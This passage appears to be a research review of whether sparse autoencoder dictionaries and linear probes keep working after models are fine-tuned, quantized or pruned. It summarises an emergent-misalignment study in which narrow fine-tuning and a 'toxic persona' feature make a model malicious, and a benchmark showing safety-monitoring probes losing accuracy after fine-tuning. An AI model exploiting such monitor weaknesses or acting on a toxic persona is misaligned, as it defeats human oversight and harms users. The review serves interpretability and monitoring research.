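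The base dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as the native ones did, but their FVU was clearly worse. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features activate, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. A base dictionary would fail to reconstruct the added features, which would raise the FVU but hardly change the loss. They also tried rescaling the instruction-tuned activations to the average length of the base model's. This lowered L0 but made the tradeoff between sparsity and error very slightly worse, so a difference in average length doesn't explain the gap.

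*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) gives figures for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Replacing activations with a Gemma Scope dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.8631 in the base model, which the dictionary came from, and by 0.8860 in the chat model. Transfer added only about 0.02 to the increase, but the increase was already large in the base model. Good transfer only means that a dictionary is about as good on the target as on the source, and it may be poor on both.

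### Fine-tuning for mathematics and code

The course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested models that developers had fine-tuned for specific tasks. One was MetaMath-Mistral-7B, trained on mathematics problems, and the other was a version of the original Gemma 2B trained on Python code. The project's authors took existing dictionaries for the two base models, from layer 8 of Mistral and layer 6 of Gemma, and applied them to 256,000 tokens of the text on which the dictionaries had been trained. Like Kissane and colleagues, they left out extreme activations when they measured loss and explained variance. They didn't train native dictionaries, so the comparison is with each dictionary's performance on its own base model:

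| Model | L0 | Increase in loss | Explained variance | Features that never activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 83 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2B base | 54 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 48.1% |
| Gemma 2B, Python | 85 | 4.21 | −10.27 | 0.1% |

The Mistral dictionary transferred about as well as in the chat test, with almost the same effect on the loss but a somewhat worse reconstruction. The Gemma dictionary did not transfer successfully. Nearly half of its features had never activated on the base model, yet almost all of these activated on the code model, though the sampled ones did so only weakly. The average cosine between the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, so this simple measure was consistent with both transfer results.

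The Gemma result doesn't show that training on code makes a dictionary fail. The dictionary came from the base model, but according to the project, the code model descends from the instruction-tuned Gemma. The two models are therefore separated by two rounds of training, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that Gemma dictionaries fail after the first, instruction tuning. Measuring the effect of code training alone would require a dictionary for the instruction-tuned model or a code model trained directly from the base.

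### Reconstructing one important direction

Average reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well a dictionary reconstructs the particular direction a user needs. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Gemma Scope's base dictionaries to study how the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then measured the cosine between this direction and its reconstruction. The cosine was 0.86 (about 31°) for the base dictionary and 0.98 (about 11°) for a chat dictionary.

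Their chat dictionaries were the base dictionaries trained further on a large set of real conversations. This further training used a different model and a different kind of text, so some of the improvement may come from the conversations rather than from the chat model's activations. Training the base dictionaries further on the same conversations, but with the base model's activations, would separate the two effects.

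Yeo and colleagues also measured the loss on the model's own answers to ordinary instructions. The loss without any dictionary was 0.299, and the dictionaries raised it by these amounts:

| Layer | Base dictionary | Loss recovered | Chat dictionary | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.032 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.165 | 0.98 | 0.036 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.179 | 0.98 | 0.029 | 1.00 |
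| 15 | 0.146 | 0.98 | 0.022 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.128 | 0.99 | 0.028 | 1.00 |

The base dictionaries did roughly four to seven times as much damage, but loss recovered differed by only one or two percentage points. Yeo and colleagues considered the difference unimportant for their work because they selected features using the prompts, where the two kinds of dictionary had similar losses. The difference would matter more to someone who monitors or edits the model while it generates text.

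### A frozen dictionary in a safety investigation

OpenAI relied on this kind of transfer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studied why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained a dictionary with 2.1 million features at the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used text from the model's pretraining data because they expected the representations most important for generalization to form during pretraining. They then applied the dictionary to the post-trained GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning it on bad examples.

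Their method needs one fixed dictionary, because it compares each feature's average activation in the two versions of the model. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that increased most and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. Adding the direction of one feature, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

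The steering results are good evidence that these ten features still mattered after fine-tuning. But they don't measure how much of the fine-tuned model's activations the dictionary reconstructed. If fine-tuning had also created an important new direction, ranking the dictionary's existing features couldn't have revealed it.

### Late layers and repeated updates

Kissane and colleagues tested only one middle layer in each model, and the mathematics and code project used even earlier layers. Tests from 2026 suggest that dictionaries for late layers transfer less well. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and native dictionaries at six layers of the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The two kinds of dictionary had nearly identical effects on the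 loss when inserted at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary did worse, especially on the model's own answers to instructions.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested frozen dictionaries across five successive model updates. In each generation, they trained a model only on text that the previous generation had written. They gave a second copy of the model the same amount of training on real text, to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of extra training. They report how much worse the dictionaries did on the first model than on the second.

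For Pythia-160M, this gap grew over the generations in reconstruction error, explained variance and L0, with all three dictionary sizes and all three designs. The largest dictionary deteriorated most. In Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 stayed largely stable, layer 12 developed a moderate gap, and layer 19 developed a large and growing one. Further training of the dictionaries removed most of the reconstruction gap, though in Pythia the individual features remained less informative. The model updates were severe, and by the fifth generation perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Gupte and colleagues trained only one sequence of models for each condition, so they can't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

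They explain the gradual decline with a simplified dictionary that keeps only the $k$ directions with the most variance. Let $P_0$ be the projection onto the old directions, $P_t$ the projection onto the best directions for the updated model, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the updated model's activations. The extra error from keeping the old dictionary is

$$S = \text{tr}[(P_t - P_0)\Sigma].$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 9 along their main axis and 1 across it, and the dictionary keeps only the direction of the main axis. If an update turns the main axis by an angle $\theta$, the error rises by $8\sin^2\theta$. One 10° turn raises the FVU from 10% to 12.4%, but three such turns in the same direction raise it to 30%. This may be one reason a dictionary can pass a test after one small update and fail after several more.

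Real dictionaries also have thresholds, so their features can change more than their inputs. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the raw activations' cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.96 throughout fine-tuning, but the feature activations diverged substantially, most of all in deeper layers.

Recent dictionary collections differ in how well they cover chat models. Google's page *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists separate dictionaries for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 at all five sizes, so users of those chat models don't need to rely on dictionaries transferring from the base models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, but six are base models, and using those six collections on chat versions requires transfer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents dictionaries for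 the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people deploy.

### When a good score is misleading

Loss recovered has another problem besides its weak zero baseline. The loss compares a model's predictions with the actual text, and fine-tuning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A base dictionary may therefore lower the loss by removing some of what fine-tuning added. This could explain an odd result for Qwen in the tests by Kissane and colleagues. On the chat model, the base dictionary raised the loss by 0.24 and the native one raised it by 0.43, although the base dictionary explained much less of the variance (59.2% against 76.1%).

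Base dictionaries sometimes lowered Gemma 2 9B's loss on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues point out that post-training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write. Yeo and colleagues' data show the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, where the loss on harmful prompts was 5.646 without a dictionary and between 5.365 and 5.635 with a base dictionary, depending on the layer. A dictionary that makes a chat model more like its base model is a poor tool for studying what fine-tuning changed. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the dictionary, rather than with the text, would expose this problem.

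A dictionary that has learned little can also score well on cross-entropy loss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries in which some parts were kept at their starting values. These dictionaries matched fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss, but those with an untrained decoder had an explained variance of only 0.27 to 0.43, compared with 0.81 after full training.

But explained variance can be misleading too. In many models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. Suppose this direction has a share $w_1$ of the total variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly. The error in everything else is then approximately

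$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}.$$

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. If an update doubled that error to 66%, the total variance explained would fall only to about 99.93%. The effect is milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained fraction of variance is about 2.1 times as large outside the main direction as it is overall.

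A dominant direction might also explain why the Gemma 2B dictionary in the mathematics and code project explained 97% of its own model's variance but raised the loss by 0.51, while Mistral's explained only 68% and raised the loss by 0.15. Conversely, if a frozen dictionary fails mainly on the extreme activations, explained variance can become negative, as with Qwen's −160%, even if the reconstruction of ordinary tokens is still usable. Leaving out the first token of each text is a partial remedy. When Delisle and Tan did this, the main direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

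A high score doesn't even guarantee that the input came from a language model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied one small transformer's dictionary to others trained from different random seeds. Explained variance was negative at every internal hook point, and in larger dictionaries the average fell as low as −6.56. But on random Gaussian noise with matching mean and covariance, it was between 0.94 and 0.98 at those hook points.

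## Tests of whether a numbered feature keeps its meaning

The features in a dictionary are numbered, and researchers label each one, usually after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Suppose feature 4,012 of a base model's dictionary activates on dates. After an update to the model, the dictionary may still reconstruct activations well even though feature 4,012 now activates on something else.

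Researchers use two methods to check whether a feature has kept its meaning. They can freeze the dictionary, run the same text through both models and compare when each feature activates. Each feature's number and direction stay fixed, so any difference comes from the model. Or they can train a new dictionary on the updated model and look for a counterpart to each old feature. The new dictionary can contain features that the old one lacks, but two dictionaries trained on the same model also differ, so researchers have to subtract that baseline difference before attributing a change to the update.

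### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much features differ between dictionaries trained on the same model with the same text in the same order, when only the random seed that sets the starting weights changes. They paired features using the Hungarian algorithm, which matches each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

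Dictionaries trained from different seeds shared 42% of their features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per dictionary, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, activated on fragments inside longer words.

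The overlap fell with more features and with more active features per token, and it rose with longer training. TopK dictionaries overlapped less than older designs that penalize the total size of the feature activations (an L1 penalty). These differences probably partly explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older kind, found that over 90% of features were shared.

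Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, and 36% of the features match. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many features match between two dictionaries trained on the base model with different seeds. If 42% do, fine-tuning accounts for a drop of only about 6 percentage points. Both comparisons must also treat seeds the same way, because dictionaries that start from the same weights are likely to end up more alike. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so matches between two of them may be partly a product of that choice.

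### Feature drift after fine-tuning

Using a frozen dictionary avoids differences caused by random training seeds. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used frozen dictionaries to test whether fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate ("feature drift") rather than creating new ones. They studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each base model, they trained dictionaries at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with exactly 100 active per token.

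Galichin and colleagues first split the increase in reconstruction error into parts due to the text and the weights. Moving the base model from web text to conversations raised the FVU by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model, on the same conversations, added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. The kind of text thus mattered more than the fine-tuning, as in the Mistral tests by Kissane and colleagues. The split might differ if the model were changed before the text, but the experiment didn't include the chat model on web text. Qwen2.5 showed almost no degradation at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models.

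A frozen dictionary might transfer simply because the two models' activations are nearly identical. To look past the easy cases, they ran 10 million tokens of web text through both models and kept only the positions where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They computed two measures on them. The Explained Ratio is

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{chat},\ \text{SAE}(x_{chat}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{chat},\ x_{base})},$$

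where MSE is the mean squared error. It compares the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation with a crude substitute, the base model's activation on the same token. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer. The Intersection Ratio compares the sets of active features, $f_{base}$ and $f_{chat}$:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{base} \cap f_{chat}|}{|f_{base} \cup f_{chat}|}.$$

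The ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the IR from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, an IR of 0.1 means the two models share about 18 active features on a token, and an IR of 0.5 means they share about 67. The dictionary therefore reconstructed the changed activations fairly well, but with a substantially different set of features.

The ER is a lenient test because its denominator, the squared distance between the two models' activations, grows as the models diverge. If two activations have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, their squared distance is 0.2, so an ER of 0.5 means a squared error of 0.1. At a cosine of 0.5, the squared distance is 1, and the same ER means a squared error of 0.5.

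The IR probably overstates the change. It covers only the tokens where the activations moved most, and it counts a barely active feature the same as a dominant one. These dictionaries use TopK, like the one Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o, so a feature can also drop out because others have grown stronger, even if its own value hasn't changed. Adding random noise of the same size to the base model's activations would show how low the IR falls without any meaningful change.

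Galichin and colleagues then studied refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ranked each model's features by how much more strongly the features activated on harmful requests than on harmless ones, at the last position before the answer. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same in both models. Intervening on directions built from the chat model's top features changed how often the chat model refused, while the base model's top features had much less effect. If these features are typical, a label written from base-model examples could describe a feature accurately in the base model but miss what it does in the chat model.

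However, the figure of 5 in 64 does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the chat model received each request in its chat template and the base model received it in a plain format. The activations therefore came from different tokens. Running both models on the same formatted text would separate the effect of the template from the effect of the weights.

The refusal case doesn't rule out new features either. The best combination of the 64 chat-model features had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounted for about 26% of the direction's squared length. The rest could lie in other existing features or in directions that the base dictionary doesn't contain.

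### Looking for features that are new to the chat model

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models at once, so it can represent a feature that only one of them has. For each token it computes a single set of feature activations from the two models' activations together, then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder. Feature $j$ thus has one number and two directions, $d_j^{base}$ and $d_j^{chat}$. If fine-tuning created the feature, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this by comparing the two lengths:

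$$\Delta_{norm}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert)}\right).$$

A feature scores 0.5 when its chat and base directions have equal length, and 0.975 when the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.05. Any feature that scores above 0.9 usually counts as "chat-only".

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this rule produces many false discoveries when the crosscoder is trained with an L1 penalty. For each active feature, the penalty increases with the lengths of both of its directions. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, training can lower the total loss by removing the base direction, even though this adds a small reconstruction error. They call this complete shrinkage.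 In the other failure, latent decoupling, different features reconstruct the base model's version of the concept. They even found pairs of features, one labelled chat-only and the other base-only, whose directions had a cosine of 1, so each pair was apparently a single shared concept with two feature numbers.

To detect such cases, they find the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best explains the base model's activations $h^{base}$:

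$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i) \rVert^2.$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{chat}$. A ratio $\beta_j^{base}/\beta_j^{chat}$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, because the deleted concept remains in the error, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

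Minder and colleagues tested this at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. An L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed at least one of the two tests. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a batch of text and puts no direct penalty on the lengths of the directions. Its chat-only features showed almost no sign of either problem. They included features for false information, personal questions put to the model, template tokens and several triggers of refusal. Minder and colleagues report that these features affect the chat model's behavior.

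Fine-tuning therefore seems to reuse old features and add some new ones. The two studies both examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B, and one emphasized existing features while the other emphasized new ones. They are less opposed than they look, because the difference comes partly from their tools. A frozen dictionary can describe a new direction only as an unusual mixture of old features plus some error. A crosscoder may give a separate number to a mixture of old features that the chat model uses often. One could test this by measuring how well a few features from the base dictionary reconstruct each chat-specific crosscoder direction.

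Someone who already has a labelled dictionary can't reuse its labels with a crosscoder, because the crosscoder's features have new numbers. The same problem arises in experiments with dictionaries shared by several models, unless those dictionaries start from the old one.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

Pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, so pretraining checkpoints are a harder test. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M in *Learning to Read Out*. They fitted the dictionaries to the rows of the unembedding matrix (one row per vocabulary token) rather than to activations, so their results are only indirect evidence about ordinary sparse autoencoders.

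A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed the final matrix but failed on early ones. Training a separate dictionary at every checkpoint fixed the reconstruction, but then feature 4,012 at one checkpoint had no connection to feature 4,012 at the next. He and colleagues solved this with a crosscoder trained across checkpoints. Each vocabulary token has a single code for the whole run, and each checkpoint has its own decoder, so a feature keeps its number while its direction and strength change. With 8,192 features, the crosscoder explained 78% of the variance using about 204 features per row. The separate dictionaries explained 73% to 82% using 925 to 1,150 per row.

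A dictionary of this kind has to be fitted to all the checkpoints together, so it can't be prepared before an update exists. But it can be extended to checkpoints between those it was trained on. He and colleagues left out eight checkpoints, then averaged the encoders and decoders of the neighboring checkpoints to cover each one. The explained variance was within 0.011 of what the dictionary achieved on checkpoints it had been trained on. All eight came from step 10,000 or later, well after steps 512 to 1,600, when the unembedding matrix reorganizes most.

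In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features from different checkpoints if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5 across 20,000 token positions. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold within the first 1% of training. Very few features could be followed for long. Of the 2,408 features active at the end of Pythia-160M's training, 51 belonged to a lineage that had been stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start. Some of the other lineages must have broken because dictionaries vary between training runs, not because the model changed.

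By step 1,000, each of the 51 stable features already activated on much the same tokens as it would at the end, but its decoder direction was still nearly unrelated to its final one. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionary, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the 51 features (0.90). A feature can therefore keep its meaning, in the sense of responding to the same text, while its direction changes so much that steering with the old one adds the wrong vector.

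The features that mattered most were also hard to label. Removing the 19 least interpretable features, many of which respond to broken characters and stray fragments of text, raised the loss by 0.91, with a very wide confidence interval (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which had clear labels, barely changed the loss.

Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning, too, will rotate the features' directions and preserve their activation patterns. In feature drift, by contrast, the directions stay the same and the activation patterns change. They have not tested the prediction, and the Intersection Ratio cannot distinguish the two possibilities. A frozen dictionary's directions cannot move, so its set of active features would also change if fine-tuning rotated a concept's direction. A better test would be to train a copy of the base dictionary briefly on the chat model's activations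 and see whether its features recover their old activation patterns with slightly different directions.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization is a cleaner case because it introduces no new training data and is not meant to teach the model anything. Duan's frozen-dictionary test, whose 7-bit result on Gemma-2-2B was mentioned earlier, also covered Pythia-70M and other levels of rounding. Duan correlated each feature's activations before and after rounding on the same tokens, and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower.

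Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6. If rounding doubles all of them, the correlation is still 1 and the feature counts as surviving, even though a fixed threshold could now flag more tokens. If rounding instead changes only the 6 to 0, the correlation drops to 0.40 and the feature counts as damaged.

Duan restricted the results to features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens:

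| Bits per weight | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371% |

At 6 bits, only about half of Gemma's active features survived. None of the others fell into the damaged range, so their activations were less precise but still related to the originals.

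The perplexity figures for Gemma are somewhat suspect. Before any rounding, its perplexity was 459, compared with 68 for Pythia-70M, a model about a thirtieth of its size. Duan had cut the text into short blocks, which removes context. With a longer sliding window, Gemma's perplexity fell to 46, and the 6-bit model's perplexity was 3.5% lower than the original's instead of 4.0% higher. On either test, perplexity misses feature damage, since it moved by only a few percent while nearly half the features changed. But the apparent improvement may be due more to the test than to the rounding.

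The survival rates depend on the cutoff and the layer. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive if the cutoff is 0.8, and 44% if it is 0.95. After block 2 of the same model, instead of block 4, 99.95% survive at the usual cutoff. Duan also used the simplest rounding method. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ round more carefully, so the 4-bit row probably overstates how many features are lost in deployed 4-bit models.

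A simple classifier that used only each feature's activations in the original model predicted which features would survive at 6 bits, with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. The best single predictor was the feature's highest activation. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by this measure survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This makes sense if rounding adds roughly similar noise everywhere and weak features have less signal to lose. A user who relies on a few strong features can therefore expect much better results than average.

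Pruning harmed many of the same features as quantization. Duan set the smallest weights to zero until the pruned model's perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit model. Of the features that failed under either method, 86% failed under both in Pythia and 79% in Gemma.

### Removing weights

Pruning methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones. Wanda ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the input it acts on, and SparseGPT also uses correlations between inputs. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why this matters for a frozen dictionary. If pruning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, and $\Sigma$ is the average of the products of the layer's inputs, then the average squared change in the layer's output is

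$$\varepsilon^2 = \text{tr}(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top).$$

Removing a weight of 0.1 whose input has an average square of 100 adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to $\varepsilon^2$. Removing a weight of 0.5 whose input has an average square of 1 adds only 0.25. Of these two weights, magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 and Wanda removes the 0.5.

They applied all three methods to four models and measured the effects with SAEBench, a set of tests for dictionaries. One test switches off the ten features most closely tied to a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when a classifier is supposed to judge the person's profession, and measures how much the classifier improves. Another checks whether switching off the features for one class hurts only that class. These are the results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B with half the weights removed:

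| Measure (higher is better) | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of predictions with and without the dictionary | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Explained variance | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Removing a misleading clue | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Affecting only the intended class | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the agreement score by less than 3%, but it lowered scores on the two tests of individual features by 57% and 79%. Wanda pruning left the agreement score unchanged but still lowered the other two scores by 21% and 28%.

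Some of this loss may come from damage to the model itself. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that removing half of Gemma-2-2B's weights by magnitude raised its perplexity from 410 to over 300,000. A dictionary can't find useful features if the model no longer computes them. The results for Wanda and SparseGPT are more relevant to compressed models that people would use.

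Training a new dictionary does not clearly help. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with Wanda and compared the original dictionary with one trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream at layer 12, the new dictionary explained slightly more variance (88.3% against 86.7%) but raised the loss by more (0.17 against 0.11). They also tested whether editing a dictionary's features could change one attribute of an entity without changing others. The new dictionary did better on three attributes of cities, and the old one on three attributes of Nobel prize winners. They did not compare the features one by one, so the old dictionary's good scores don't show that its labels still fit, though a user who keeps it has labels to check.

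Borobia and colleagues also tested frozen dictionaries, and one of their results is a strong reason not to rely on reconstruction. After Wanda removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the original model's dictionary had an FVU of only 0.024, compared with 0.011 before pruning. They conclude that users of Wanda can keep their dictionaries. But the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it had largely lost the ability to predict text. Reconstruction may have stayed accurate because a few very large directions dominate the variance.

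Most of Borobia and colleagues' study compares retrained dictionaries, whose features also vary with the random seed. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbor and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of features, far below the 30% to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, possibly because Borobia and colleagues trained on 1.5 million tokens rather than billions. But dictionaries for the original model and a lightly pruned version matched on 50% to 80% of features. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that they are measuring real effects of pruning.

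The high match rate between the original and pruned models presumably has a simpler cause, the shared starting weights. Those comparisons used seed 0 on both sides, whereas the baseline used different seeds, and pruning a model can't make its features more similar to the original's than the original's are to themselves. The trend across the pruned models is more informative, because the seed stays the same. For Gemma 3 1B under magnitude pruning, the match fell from 73% with a fifth of the weights removed to 1% with three fifths removed.

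The shared seed also complicates their most surprising finding, that rarely active features survive pruning best. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. But a rarely active feature gets fewer updates during training, so it may stay closer to its starting direction, which was the same in both dictionaries. Duan's tests avoid this problem because they used frozen dictionaries, and there too frequently active features were more likely to fail. The pattern is therefore probably real, though the size of the effect in retrained dictionaries is uncertain.

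Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features are the ones the model relies on. They switched off single features from the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched and measured the change in the model's predictions. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched, and the averages were similarly close in the other models. They conclude that survival is unrelated to importance. However, to switch off a feature they replaced the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which changes the predictions even when every feature is left on. If they compared the result with the untouched model, this error would be the same for both groups and could easily hide a difference. Comparing with the model running on the full reconstruction would remove the error.

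## Tests of frozen probes on updated models

A linear probe depends on a single direction, so it may still work after an update that changes thousands of dictionary features. Two 2026 studies tested frozen probes on updated models, with results that seem to conflict. When Duan fine-tuned two models with small adapters, the frozen probe lost at least 0.05 AUC in 45% of the tests. Tsatsos moved probes from base models to successors that developers had trained much more heavily, and the largest average loss on the main test set was 0.011.

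### The staleness benchmark

Duan trained linear probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to monitor four properties. The harmfulness probes detected harmful requests, and the privacy probes detected personal information. The high-stakes probes distinguished artificial prompts about serious situations from matched prompts about minor ones. The refusal-compliance probes used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts containing alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe prompts. Despite these probes' name, the XSTest labels show whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refused it.

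For each property, Duan fitted probes at six layers and on five random subsets of the training data, then tested every probe under 12 updates. Five of the updates were quantization methods. Six came from three LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal information from text. Duan tested each of these both as a runtime adapter and merged into the weights. The last update was a QLoRA adapter trained for safety. With two models and four properties, this gives 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three of the quantized checkpoints didn't exist for Gemma, which left 2,520.

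Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. If $A_{base}$ is a probe's AUC on the original model and $A_{post}$ its AUC after the update, then

$$\text{big drop:}\ A_{post} - A_{base} \le -0.05, \qquad \text{operational failure:}\ A_{post} < 0.70.$$

Only cells with an $A_{base}$ of at least 0.75 counted, and all 2,520 met this condition. Every operational failure is therefore also a big drop. These are the results by type of update:

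| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization with INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, runtime adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
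| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused big drops in only 16 of 840 cells, or 1.9%. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning held at any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, with big drops in less than 7% of cells for quantization and more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

The merged adapters were a control for the serving software. The median difference in AUC between merged and runtime adapters was zero, and of the cells with a large drop in either condition, 98% had one in both. The drops were therefore caused by the weight changes, not by how the software applied them.

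The 1,680 fine-tuning cells are not independent. They come from eight trained adapters, four per model, and the five probes in each group share most of their training data. Duan's confidence interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the cells as independent, so it is surely too narrow. However, Duan retrained the safety adapter with three seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so one unlucky training run probably does not explain that adapter's results.

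The table also doesn't show that QLoRA is worse for probes than LoRA, because the QLoRA adapter was trained only for safety, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training. A fair comparison would use only the safety LoRA.

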